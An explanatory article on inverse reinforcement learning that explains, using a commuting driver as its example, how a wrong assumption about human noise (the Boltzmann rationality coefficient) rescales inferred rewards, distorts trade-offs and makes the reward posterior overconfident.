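# How wrong assumptions about human error distort rewards inferred from behavior

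## How a reward is inferred from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what an agent wants from what it does. These methods search for a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, that would explain the agent's behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function and searches for behavior that earns a high score. Biologists have used IRL to study animals, and engineers use it when they can't write a good reward function by hand. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name Google Maps as the largest published application they know of. Its developers used 110 million trips to estimate how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

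A mistake can look like a preference. A driver who takes the slow road may enjoy the view or may have missed a turn. No inverse reinforcement learning method can estimate which explanation is more likely without some assumption about how people err. How much a wrong assumption matters depends on what the inferred reward is used for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a machine built only to imitate a person can do well with a reward that doesn't match the person's motives. If the aim is to learn what the person wants, the reward has to be right.

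### A drive to work

Suppose a driver can take either of two roads from home to work each morning. The ring road goes straight to work and takes 30 minutes. The town road reaches a river after 10 minutes, where the driver chooses between a bridge (10 more minutes) and a tunnel (20 more).

The places where the driver has to choose, home and the river, are states, and the roads on offer at each are actions. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward is a number attached to each step; suppose this driver cares only about time and loses 1 for every ten minutes. The return is the sum of the rewards over the trip: −2 by the bridge, −3 by the tunnel, −3 by the ring road. (In longer problems a discount factor between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that come later. A short drive can do without it.)

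The Q-value, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. If the driver acts as well as possible after that action, it is the optimal Q-value, Q\*. At home, Q\* is −3 for the ring road and −2 for the town road, because a driver who chooses well at the river takes the bridge. So the town road is better by 1.

In an IRL problem, the observer typically has the map and a record of the roads taken, and has to recover a reward as close as possible to the driver's own. Even if the driver makes no mistakes, more than one reward can fit the record. Someone who always crosses the bridge may lose 1 unit of reward per ten minutes, or 7, or may like bridges. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) note in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere also fits, since it makes every route optimal.

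### From values to probabilities, and back

The usual assumption about error is Boltzmann rationality. The demonstrator, meaning the person whose behavior the observer records, chooses an option with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its value:

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s,b)), or in short P(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a)).

The sum is over all actions b available in state s, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. This function is called the softmax. β is the rationality coefficient. When β is 0, the driver is equally likely to take any road, and as β goes to infinity, the probability that the driver takes the best road approaches 1.

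Only differences between Q-values matter here. With two options, the odds on the better one are exp(β × difference). For a difference of 1, as at the driver's home, the better road gets 62 percent of the choices at β = 0.5, 73 percent at β = 1 and 99.3 percent at β = 5. At β = 5 the driver ends up on the ring road about one morning in 150. Note that β means something only relative to the units of the reward: a driver who loses 1 per ten minutes and has β = 2 behaves exactly like one who loses 2 and has β = 1. (Notation varies. Rawat and Rust reserve the letter β for the discount factor, and describe the noise by σ, the inverse of the rationality coefficient.)

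This formula gives the probability of behavior given a reward. Inference needs the reverse, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(R|D) ∝ P(D|R) × P(R), with P(D|R) = P(a₁|s₁,R) × P(a₂|s₂,R) × …

P(R) is the prior, the probability of a candidate reward R before anyone has watched the driver. P(D|R) is the likelihood of the record D if R is the true reward. P(R|D) is the reward posterior, the probability of R after observing D. Ramachandran and Amir proposed this scheme in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), with optimal Q-values in the exponent of the likelihood. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues still call this likelihood the standard model in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Multiplying the probabilities of separate choices treats those choices as independent given the reward. Ramachandran and Amir justified this step by assuming that the demonstrator follows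 a single, unchanging policy.

Suppose the observer is considering two candidate rewards and initially thinks they are equally likely. Under the "time" reward, the driver is as described above. Under the "calm" reward, the driver also dislikes town traffic, which lowers the value of the town road by 2, to −4, and makes the ring road better by 1. Over five mornings, the driver takes the town road four times and the ring road once. Each town-road morning multiplies the odds for "time" by exp(β), and the ring-road morning divides them by the same factor, so the final odds are exp(3β). (The choices at the river are equally probable under both candidates, so they don't affect the odds.) At β = 1, the odds are about 20 to 1, or a posterior probability of 95 percent. Because β is in the exponent, the observer's confidence in "time" depends on the value of β they assume.

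With two candidate rewards, computing the posterior takes only arithmetic. With a continuum of rewards, it usually can't be computed exactly, so Ramachandran and Amir drew samples from it using a random walk through the space of reward functions. Each step needs only the ratio between the posterior probabilities of two neighboring rewards, so there is no need to calculate the normalizing constant omitted by the proportionality sign.

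A navigation system could now plan on the driver's behalf. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the one that is optimal for the posterior mean reward. Regret measures what the driver loses if the inference is wrong. It is the return of the best policy for the true reward minus the return of the best policy for the inferred reward, with both returns calculated using the true reward. If the system settles on "calm" and sends the time-minded driver round the ring road, regret is 1, or ten minutes a morning. If it only overestimates how much the driver minds delay by a factor of three, it still picks the bridge and regret is zero, even though the inferred numbers are far from the true ones.

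### Why perfect choice gave way to noisy choice

Early IRL assumed a flawless demonstrator. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out to extract a reward from "observed, optimal behavior". In the example of the five mornings above, a driver who never errs and takes both roads must value them equally, so the one morning on the ring road cancels the evidence of a preference from the other four. Rawat and Rust describe the same difficulty across a population, where people in the same observed situation choose differently and a model with a single best action per state cannot explain why. Ziebart and colleagues raised a related objection to methods that look for a reward under which the demonstrated route is clearly better than the alternatives. Often no such reward exists, either because the driver is imperfect or because the model leaves out something the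 driver can see.

If people are assumed to choose perfectly, an all-zero reward is consistent with any behavior. Allowing for noise fixes this. Under Boltzmann rationality, an all-zero reward predicts random choices, so consistent choices are evidence against it. The rate of mistakes also becomes evidence of how much the options differ in reward.

The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed the general form of this formula before IRL existed, in his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*. In Luce's ratio rule, as Decision Science News summarizes it, every option has a positive strength, and the probability of choosing it is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. Setting the strength to exp(βQ) gives the Boltzmann model. Luce derived the rule from an axiom that the odds between two options stay the same regardless of which other options are available. According to *A Characterization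 of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, that derivation requires choice data from every possible set of options, which most experiments cannot supply.

Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions, in work that Rawat and Rust trace to Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices and Rust's 1987 work on sequences of choices. In this account, the driver makes no mistakes. Each road's value gets a random shock every morning (a friend to pick up, a craving for a certain bakery) that the driver knows about and the observer does not, and the driver takes the road with the highest total. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel (type 1 extreme-value) distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell, the choice probabilities are a softmax with β equal to one over the scale of the shocks. The formula therefore fits equally well whether the driver makes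 mistakes or has private reasons.

Many probability distributions over routes share the average features of the routes people were seen to take, such as miles of highway or number of left turns. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with maximum entropy, which favors no route beyond what those averages require. In a road network without random events, this makes a route's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. They tested the method on 12 weeks of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. On 7,403 trips held out for testing, the predicted route shared an average of 78.8 percent of its distance with the real one. The average was 77.3 percent for a softmax over optimal Q-values, 75.3 percent for a method that looks for a reward under which the observed routes clearly beat the alternatives, and 72.4 percent for predicting the fastest route.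 These scores measure how well each method predicts routes, not which learned reward was closest to the drivers' true reward, which is unknown.

Skalse and Abate still list perfect choice as one of the three standard models of the demonstrator, along with the softmax over optimal Q-values and the maximum-entropy policy.

### Three versions of the Boltzmann model

"Boltzmann-rational" leaves open what the options are and how to value them, and the literature has three common answers.

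A softmax over optimal Q-values, as in Ramachandran and Amir, describes a driver who chooses a road only on reaching each fork. The driver values each road as if all later choices will be perfect, but can err at those forks too.

A maximum-entropy, or soft-optimal, policy maximizes the expected return plus 1/β times the entropy of its choices. Its choices also follow a softmax, but over soft Q-values, which replace the value of the best continuation with a smoothed maximum over all continuations, (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ). At the river, with β = 1, the smoothed maximum of −1 and −2 is about −0.69, so merely having a second crossing makes the town road more attractive. Skalse and Abate defend the entropy bonus as a rough picture of limited rationality, giving the example of a traveler who prefers a direct train to a slightly faster trip with connections that could be missed. Rawat and Rust see no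 reason why people should care about the entropy of their own choices, but they show that the same term appears in the economists' model as the expected value of the hidden shocks, which is easier to believe.

In the remaining version, the person chooses among whole trajectories, with P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β × return). This version also covers a person comparing just two trajectories and saying which is better.

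For the drive to work at β = 1, the versions give these probabilities:

| Route | Minutes | Softmax over optimal Q-values | Soft-optimal policy | Choice between whole routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town road, bridge | 20 | 53% | 58% | 58% |
| Town road, tunnel | 30 | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Ring road | 30 | 27% | 21% | 21% |

The tunnel and the ring road take equally long, yet the softmax over optimal Q-values favors the ring road, because the tunnel and the bridge both start on the town road and split its probability. Ziebart and colleagues illustrated this with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. If the choice is made at each fork, the separate route gets 50 percent and the other two get 25 percent each, while a choice between whole routes gives each a third. They consider the fork-by-fork result a defect because the best policy may not be the most probable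 one. But it could equally be an accurate description of people who decide at each fork.

The soft-optimal policy and the trajectory model, which chooses between whole routes, agree here because outcomes on this map are certain. They can differ when outcomes are random. For example, suppose one road returns −3 for certain and another returns −1 or −5 with equal chance. The averages are equal, so both kinds of softmax over Q-values split the choices evenly. The trajectory model, in the simplified form that Ziebart and colleagues use for random environments, weights each action by the average of exp(return), which at β = 1 makes the gamble 3.8 times as likely as the safe road. In effect, it treats the driver as able to choose the outcome as well as the road. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) uses the soft-optimal policy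 for demonstrations because a person in a random environment cannot select a trajectory in advance.

### Level, shape and independence

The assumed model of the demonstrator is misspecified when it doesn't match the process that produced the behavior. Skalse and Abate think misspecification is unavoidable outside very narrow domains, because a complete account of how preferences lead to behavior would answer many of the main questions of psychology. The mismatch in the model's noise can occur in three places.

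The noise level is how often and how far the demonstrator strays from the best option. In the Boltzmann model, the coefficient β sets this level. The learner assumes a value, β̂, which may be higher or lower than the β that describes the demonstrator.

The shape of the error distribution can be wrong whatever the noise level. The Boltzmann model makes errors exponentially rarer as the loss in reward grows. At β = 1, a blunder that loses 10 units of reward (here, 100 minutes) should happen about once for every 22,000 good choices, which is more mornings than anyone commutes in a lifetime. A commuter who falls asleep on the train home once a year does not fit this model, even if they choose sensibly on every other day. Rawat and Rust call the extreme-value assumption behind the softmax restrictive and say it is popular because it yields closed formulas, whereas normally distributed shocks would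 require heavy computation.

The independence of errors is a separate assumption, which Rawat and Rust explain in the same way. Suppose the driver wrongly believes on Monday that both river crossings are closed and takes the ring road all week. The driver has made one error, but the learner counts it five times because it multiplies five likelihoods. Shape and independence together make up the noise form. A deviation that recurs in the same direction in similar situations is a systematic error. For example, no positive value of β fits a driver who picks the worse of two roads most of the time.

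In practice, researchers often pay little attention even to the level of rationality, β. Ghosal and colleagues list well-known papers that leave β out of the formula, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. Other papers they list use one default value for every kind of human feedback, although comparing two trajectories may be much easier than demonstrating a good one. Their experiments suggest that such defaults do harm mainly when they overstate people's rationality.

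## What a wrong noise level does to the estimated reward

A learner that assumes the wrong β often recovers a reward that is wrong only in its units. In the Boltzmann formula, β and the Q-values appear only as the product βQ. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant multiplies every return, and so every optimal Q-value, by the same constant. A demonstrator with coefficient β and reward R therefore behaves exactly like one with coefficient β̂ and reward (β/β̂)R. If the learner assumes β̂ and nothing else restricts the rewards it can consider, then with enough data it arrives at

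R̂ = (β/β̂) × R, up to the ambiguities that remain even when β̂ is correct.

The driver has β = 1 and loses 1 per ten minutes. A learner with β̂ = 2 infers a loss of 0.5 per ten minutes, and a learner with β̂ = 0.5 infers a loss of 2. Overestimating β shrinks the inferred reward because the learner assumes the driver chooses carefully, so when the driver takes the slower river crossing about one time in four, it infers that the delay matters little to them. All of these rewards rank the routes in the same order, so regret is zero. The learner also predicts the driver's behavior correctly, provided it uses the same β̂ for prediction as for inference.

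The argument covers a softmax over optimal Q-values and a choice between whole trajectories. It also covers the soft-optimal policy, as long as the entropy term keeps its weight of 1/β. Soft Q-values then satisfy

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + E[(1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s′,a′))],

where E averages over the next state s′ and the sum runs over the actions a′ available there. Multiplying both sides by β gives an equation for βQ in which the reward appears only as βR. If a programmer puts β̂ = 2 in the softmax but leaves the entropy weight at 1, this no longer works. At the river, a loss of 0.5 per ten minutes reproduces the driver's real choices. At home, the same loss predicts the town road on 88 percent of mornings, when the driver really takes it on 79 percent. No single rescaling fits both forks.

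### What the theorems guarantee

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this result that also covers which other errors the Boltzmann model tolerates. In their setup, a true reward produces behavior through some process g. The learner assumes a different process f, and with unlimited data it converges on a reward that would produce the same behavior under f. They call f robust to g if the inferred reward is always equivalent to the true one and g never produces behavior that f could not produce.

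Their stricter notion of equivalence requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order. This happens exactly when some combination of three changes turns one reward into the other: multiplying by a positive constant, moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward, and potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back on leaving.

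By this standard, the softmax over optimal Q-values is robust only to a wrong β, and the maximum-entropy model is robust only to a wrong entropy weight. β may depend on the reward function as a whole, so it does no harm if people who care more about everything also choose more carefully. But for any given reward function, β must be the same in every state. Skalse and Abate show that the model of perfect choice isn't robust to any misspecification.

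Equivalence doesn't show how much two rewards differ, so Skalse and Abate use a distance between rewards in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They remove the effects of shaping and redistribution, scale both rewards to length 1 and take half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they are exact opposites. An error in β, however large, leaves this distance at 0. A tiny error in the discount factor, or in the assumed effects of actions, can produce a distance of about 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two rewards, treated as vectors.

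β looks so much safer than the discount factor here partly because of how the distance works. It divides out the size of the reward, so an error that only changes the size can't show up. This is reasonable if the reward's only job is to rank policies in the environment where the learner observed the demonstrator.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which environments to watch a demonstrator in. Its main analysis assumes that the demonstrator is soft-optimal and that the learner knows β. An appendix drops the assumption that β is known and derives the same rescaling by β/β̂, as long as the rescaled reward stays within a size limit that the learner imposes. The appendix also gives a bound on the resulting loss. The bound grows with the square of (β/β̂ − 1), and more demonstrations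 don't remove this loss.

The loss is compatible with zero regret because Villin and colleagues score a policy by its return plus the entropy bonus, and their learner acts soft-optimally instead of always taking the best action. Suppose two roads differ by 1 in reward, with β = 2 and β̂ = 1. The learner infers a difference of 2 and takes the better road 88 percent of the time. The rate that maximizes its score is 73 percent, so it loses about 0.07 by taking the better road too often. But if a difference of 1 means ten minutes of travel time, its trips are on average 1.5 minutes shorter than they would be at the 73 percent rate.

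Their bound also covers only very small mismatches. With the settings of their experiments (100-step trajectories and an assumed coefficient of 20), the proof requires the true and rescaled reward weights to differ by at most 1/202,000, on a scale where weight vectors can have length at most 1. The rescaling itself, however, is exact for any mismatch that keeps the weights within that length limit.

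### When part of the reward has a known scale

Scale matters once the learner already knows part of the reward. Suppose the learner knows that each minute of driving lowers the reward by 1, but doesn't know w, the value of a pretty view. A scenic route takes 2 minutes longer than the direct one, and the driver chooses it on 73 percent of mornings. Those odds are about e to 1, so β(w − 2) = 1.

If β is really 0.5, then w = 4. A learner that assumes β̂ = 2 gets w = 2.5 from the same mornings. Now a second scenic route opens that has an equally good view and adds 3 minutes. The driver would gain the equivalent of 1 minute by taking it, but the learner calculates a loss of half a minute and sends the driver the direct way. The regret is the equivalent of 1 minute per trip.

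The wrong β̂ still rescales something here, but it rescales the difference w − 2 and not the whole reward:

ŵ = 2 + (β/β̂)(w − 2).

As β̂ grows, the estimate falls toward 2, the number of minutes the driver usually gave up for the view. As β̂ shrinks toward zero, the estimate rises without limit. At β̂ = 0.1 it reaches 12, and the learner would recommend a ten-minute detour, which takes 6 minutes more than the view is worth to the driver. For the 3-minute detour, every β̂ above 1 leads to the wrong recommendation.

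More observations don't necessarily help. Suppose the learner watches the driver face each of the two detours equally often. With β = 0.5, the driver takes the 3-minute detour 62 percent of the time. If the learner assumes β̂ = 2 and fixes the penalty per minute at 1, no value of w reproduces how often the driver takes each detour, and the best fit is about 2.96. Because this is less than 3, the learner advises against the 3-minute detour, even though it has seen the driver take it more often than not.

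If the learner treated the cost of a minute as unknown too, it could fit both percentages exactly, with a cost of 0.25 per minute and a value of 1 for the view. This is the true reward divided by 4. The view is again worth four minutes, and the learner gives the right advice. So in this example, knowing the true cost of a minute makes the advice worse, because the learner combines it with a false β̂. (The poor fit in the first case is a warning sign, and known costs can help a learner to estimate β.)

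Both cases are consistent with the theorems. When the learner sees only the first detour, w = 2.5 ranks the policies correctly for that choice, and the guarantee doesn't extend to other choices. When it sees both detours, the driver's behavior is impossible under the learner's model, a case that Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness excludes.

Economists often fix part of the reward deliberately. Rawat and Rust explain that one way to choose among the many rewards that fit the same behavior is to assume that the reward of one "anchor" action is known in every state. They call this assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can give wrong predictions in a new environment even if the model fits the observed behavior perfectly. A wrong β̂ can also give wrong predictions there, even when the anchors are correct. If every anchor is 0, rescaling still works, since any multiple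 of 0 is 0. If an anchor is a known nonzero amount, such as a bus fare, it plays the same role as the cost of a minute in the example.

### When the noise differs between situations

In the detour example, the correct value of β̂ is 0.5, but sometimes no single value is correct. Suppose a driver cares equally about time and quiet, with a true weight of 1 on each. The driver chooses between fast and slow roads in the morning, when alert (β = 2), and between quiet and noisy roads late at night, when tired (β = 0.5). When the two roads differ by one unit, the driver takes the faster road 88 percent of the time and the quieter road 62 percent of the time.

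A learner that assumes β̂ = 1 throughout infers a weight of 2 for time and 0.5 for quiet, so it attributes the effect of the driver's tiredness to a weaker preference for quiet. Choosing a different constant β̂ doesn't correct this, because it rescales both weights by the same factor and their ratio stays at 4 to 1.

The error doesn't change which road looks better in the situations the learner originally observed. It is still the faster one in the morning and the quieter one at night. This agrees with another theorem in Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper. If a demonstrator takes every action with positive probability and the best ones most often, a learner that uses the Boltzmann model and considers all possible rewards will infer a reward with the right optimal policies for that environment, but it may rank the other policies wrongly.

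The inferred weights can rank roads wrongly when the driver has to trade time against quiet. A road that is one unit slower and two units quieter is worth 1 more to the driver than the alternative, but 1 less under the inferred weights. The learner is wrong about every trade where giving up one unit of time gains between one and four units of quiet.

Econometricians who model people's choices call this a problem of scale, meaning the spread of the hidden shocks in their model, or 1/β. (Some authors use "scale parameter" for β itself.) Choice data determine only the product of β and each weight, so econometricians commonly set β to 1 and report the products as their estimates. The ratio of two estimates from the same people, such as the number of minutes they would give up for a view, doesn't depend on β as long as β is constant across their choices. But a comparison of the same estimate between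 two groups depends on the β of each group. If the coefficient on travel time is twice as large for commuters as for tourists, commuters may dislike delay twice as much, or they may choose more consistently.

Researchers do make this mistake. *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis* (Davis, Burton and Kragt) uses two choice experiments to show that reported estimates can change with an arbitrary decision about how to normalize the scale, and gives examples of published papers that misread such estimates. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig and colleagues) describes an argument that much of the apparent variation in people's tastes is really variation in scale, with all of a consumer's weights scaled up or down together.

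That kind of variation doesn't affect recommendations made for one person alone, because that person's inferred weights are all wrong by the same factor. But suppose a shared taxi plans its route by adding up the inferred rewards of two passengers, one with β = 2 and the other with β = 0.5. If the planner assumes the same β̂ for both, it gives the more consistent passenger four times as much influence per unit of true reward, even though being consistent doesn't make that passenger's time more valuable.

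Models that let the noise level vary can at least partly correct for this. Davis and colleagues note in a working paper that if two groups have the same preferences and differ only in the variance of their errors, researchers can fit a logit model that gives each group its own variance. When preferences and variances both differ, even a model that allows for both may not separate them reliably.

### When the size of the reward is limited

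Rescaling also fails if the rescaled reward isn't available to the learner. Many learners limit the size of the reward, either with a hard bound or with a prior that favors small values. Villin and colleagues put a hard bound on the length of the vector of reward weights, and their algorithm moves the estimate back inside the bound after every update.

Suppose a driver has a true weight of 1 on time and 0.5 on quiet, with β = 2, and the learner assumes β̂ = 1. To match the driver's choices, the learner needs weights of 2 and 1. If it can't assign any weight above 1, the weight on time stops at 1, while the weight on quiet still reaches the required 1. The learner then treats time and quiet as equally important, although the driver cares twice as much about time. It would recommend a road that is one unit slower and 1.5 units quieter, even though taking that road lowers the driver's true reward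 by 0.25.

A bound on the length of the whole weight vector distorts the estimate less here. If the bound is just large enough to allow the true weights, and the driver makes both kinds of choice equally often, the best-fitting ratio of time to quiet is about 1.7 instead of 2. In both cases the driver is more consistent than any permitted reward can explain, so the robustness theorems don't apply.

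An upper limit on the reward's size causes this distortion only when β̂ is too low. If β̂ is too high, the rescaled reward is smaller than the true one, so it satisfies any upper limit that the true one does. A prior that favors small weights without ruling out large ones is less restrictive than a hard limit, because enough data can outweigh it.

The tightest restriction is a short list of candidate rewards. A learner choosing between the "time" and "calm" rewards can't rescale either to compensate for a wrong β̂. The record of five mornings favors "time" at any positive β̂, so an error in β̂ changes only how confident the learner is.

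## How a wrong noise level makes the inference overconfident

β̂ sets how much each choice counts as evidence. Take two candidate rewards that are mirror images of each other. Under r₁, option A is better than option B by 1, and under r₂, B is better by 1. As with the driver's "time" and "calm" rewards, each choice shifts the odds by a factor of exp(β̂), which is 1.65 at β̂ = 0.5 and 148 at β̂ = 5.

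Suppose r₁ is true and β = 0.5. The person then chooses B by mistake 38 percent of the time and has about a 13 percent chance of making six or more mistakes in ten independent choices. If exactly six of the ten are mistakes, a learner that started with equal odds ends with odds of exp(2β̂) in favor of the wrong reward. The probability it assigns to r₁ is 0.27 if β̂ = 0.5, but 0.00005 if β̂ = 5.

The 0.27 matches the actual error rate. Suppose many people have β = 0.5, half with reward r₁ and half with r₂. Among those whose ten choices split six to four, the option chosen less often is the better one in 27 percent of cases. A learner with β̂ = 5 selects the same option from the same records, so it is wrong just as often, but it assigns a probability of only 1 in 22,000 to being wrong.

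| β̂ | Confidence after one choice | Confidence after a 6–4 split | Lead needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 55% | 30 choices |
| 0.5 (correct) | 62% | 73% | 6 choices |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 3 choices |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.995% | 1 choice |

Underestimating β wastes data here, because the better option takes about 120 choices on average to build up a lead of 30, but only about 25 to build up a lead of 6. Overestimating β produces certainty from very little data, even when the favored reward fits badly. At β̂ = 5, a record like this one would occur about once in 2.5 million sets of ten choices under r₂, and about once in 54 billion under r₁. Neither reward explains the person's choices believably, but the posterior depends only on the ratio of these two probabilities.

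β̂ can change what the learner does even when it can't change which reward the record favors. Suppose the person said beforehand that they prefer A, and the learner treats this as odds of 9 to 1 on r₁. After the 6–4 record, the odds should still be 3.3 to 1 on r₁, but any β̂ above 1.1 makes the learner favor r₂. Or suppose the person stated no preference beforehand, and a compromise option is available that is 0.2 worse than the better of A and B under either reward. Choosing B has an expected loss of 0.27, so the compromise is the better decision. A learner with β̂ = 5 calculates the expected loss from B as 0.00005 and rejects the compromise.

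### Three propositions about β̂

Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain why overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it in their experiments. Proposition 1 states that if the person always chooses optimally, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any β̂, meaning that no other reward gives the observed choice a higher probability. Proposition 2 states that the learner becomes more confident as β̂ increases. Proposition 3 states that if the person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward decreases exponentially as β̂ increases. If all three held without exception, a low β̂ would be a precaution with almost no downside, but the printed proofs do not establish that they do.

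The proof of Proposition 3 shows that the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−β̂ × loss), where the loss is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one. As β̂ increases, the likelihood itself can rise before it falls. Suppose three options are worth 1, 0.9 and −10, and the person picks the second. The likelihood of the true reward is 0.33 at β̂ = 0, 0.48 at β̂ = 1 and 0.27 at β̂ = 10. A moderate β̂ helps because it explains why the person avoided the terrible option. The proposition is right for large β̂. Because the loss multiplies β̂ in the exponent, one mistake with a large loss can outweigh many good choices.

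For Proposition 2, Ghosal and colleagues measure confidence by the Shannon entropy of the posterior, −Σ P(r) log P(r), which is highest when all candidates are equally probable. The proof compares β̂ = 0, where a uniform prior stays uniform, with the limit as β̂ goes to infinity, where only rewards under which the chosen option is best keep any probability. It doesn't cover the values in between, where confidence can fall as well as rise as β̂ increases. For example, suppose two candidate rewards give A and B the values (1, 0.9) and (1, 0), with equal prior odds. After the person chooses A once, the posterior probability of (1, 0) is 50 percent at β̂ = 0, 62 percent at β̂ = 3 and just over 50 percent at β̂ = 50, because A is then almost certain under both rewards. With the mirror-image rewards and equal prior odds, confidence rises steadily with β̂, as the table shows.

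Proposition 1 is false as stated, as the same two candidates show. Its proof starts from the fact that the chosen option is the best one under the true reward. The next step is to conclude that the true reward maximizes exp(β̂ × value of the chosen option) over all rewards, with this expression taken as the likelihood. That conclusion doesn't follow, because another reward can give the chosen option a higher value. The expression also omits the likelihood's denominator, a sum over all options that differs from reward to reward. With β̂ = 1 and A chosen, the likelihood is 0.52 for (1, 0.9) and 0.73 for (1, 0). If the true reward is (1, 0.9), it therefore has the lower likelihood even though the person chose perfectly. Scaling both rewards to length 1, as Ghosal and colleagues do with the reward weights in their experiments, leaves the likelihoods at 0.52 and 0.73. More data makes the error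 worse. After 20 perfect choices of A, the odds are about 750 to 1 against the true reward.

This mistake does no harm as long as A and B are the only options, since both rewards favor A. It can do harm when the person has to trade one thing against another. Suppose a driver who never errs has a weight of 1 on time and 0.5 on quiet. The learner sees 20 choices between roads that differ by one unit of time, and one choice in which the driver takes a road that is one unit slower and three units quieter. It considers only weight vectors of length 1. At β̂ = 0.1, which assumes too much noise, the best-fitting weight on quiet is 0.17 times the weight on time. The learner therefore treats the driver's choice of the quieter road as a slip and would advise against that road, even though no other choice shows how the driver trades time against quiet. At β̂ = 5, the best-fitting weights explain all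 21 choices.

Ghosal and colleagues' advice to err toward a low β̂ rests mainly on their experiments. Their propositions support a weaker claim, that inference with a high β̂ assigns little probability to the true reward once the person has made a mistake.

### Why the scale of the reward matters

False confidence about which option is better arises only when the learner can't rescale the reward freely, as in all of these examples. Suppose instead that the learner starts with a flat prior over d, the amount by which A's reward exceeds B's, which can be positive or negative. It sees A chosen 62 times out of 100. With β̂ = 0.5, the posterior for d centers on about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.41. With β̂ = 5, it centers on about 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.041. The second posterior is ten times narrower but also ten times closer to zero, so the inferred probability that A is better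 is 99 percent in both cases.

A wrong β̂ produces false confidence in a ranking when something else fixes the size of the reward. When the size is not fixed, entropy can be a misleading measure of confidence, because scaling down the rewards lowers the posterior's entropy even if the learner is no surer which option is better.

### What the posterior settles on

When the assumed model can't match the person's behavior, the usual hope is that enough data will lead the learner to the best available approximation. Statisticians measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P\*(c) is the real probability of choice c and P_r(c) is its probability under candidate reward r and the assumed β̂, the divergence is

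D(P\*‖P_r) = Σ_c P\*(c) log [P\*(c) / P_r(c)].

The divergence D(P\*‖P_r) is zero if candidate r predicts the real probabilities exactly, and positive otherwise. After n independent choices, the log-odds of r over a rival r′ have grown by about n × [D(P\*‖P_r′) − D(P\*‖P_r)]. Because n multiplies the gap, even a small advantage eventually gives the candidate with the smallest divergence nearly all of the posterior probability, however poor its predictions are.

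In the ten-choice example with β̂ = 5, the divergence is 1.23 for r₁ and 2.46 for r₂. Both candidates predict far too few mistakes, but r₁ is closer to the actual behavior, so the evidence tends to favor it as independent errors average out. After 100 choices, the probability that the wrong option has been chosen more often than the right one is less than 1 percent.

But the closest candidate isn't always the true one, as adding a third candidate, r₀, shows. Under r₀, the person doesn't care whether they get A or B. The person really chooses A 62 percent of the time, while r₀ predicts 50 percent and r₁ with β̂ = 5 predicts 99.3 percent. The divergence of r₀ is only 0.03, so as the data accumulate, the learner becomes certain that the person is indifferent. It would then swap A for B to save a trivial amount. The learner makes this mistake whenever β̂ is above about 1.02, roughly twice the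 true value. It converges on the wrong reward however long the record is, even though the true reward is on the list and the errors are independent.

The posterior may not even converge. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set of candidates that may have more than one member, and gives an example in which it never settles down within that set. This can happen when two candidates tie. If the person is indifferent and the learner considers only r₁ and r₂, both are equally far from the truth, so the posterior never settles on either. But after 100 choices a lead of 10 for one option is typical, and at β̂ = 0.5 that lead produces odds of 148 to 1, which later choices can reverse. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior does converge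 on a single point. For more complicated models, *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) uses examples to show that putting some prior probability near the closest candidate isn't enough to guarantee convergence.

### Why the width stops measuring the error

For a continuous unknown, people usually express confidence as a credible set, a range that contains, say, 95 percent of the posterior probability. If the model is correct and the record is long, a 95 percent credible set contains the true value in about 95 percent of repeated experiments. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, showed that this no longer holds when the model is wrong.

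Under their conditions, the posterior still approaches a normal distribution centered on the maximum-likelihood estimate, and that estimate still approaches the KL-closest value. But unless the model is correct, the posterior's width generally differs from the estimate's actual scatter. The width depends on how sharply the KL divergence rises around its minimum, while the scatter also depends on how much the data vary.

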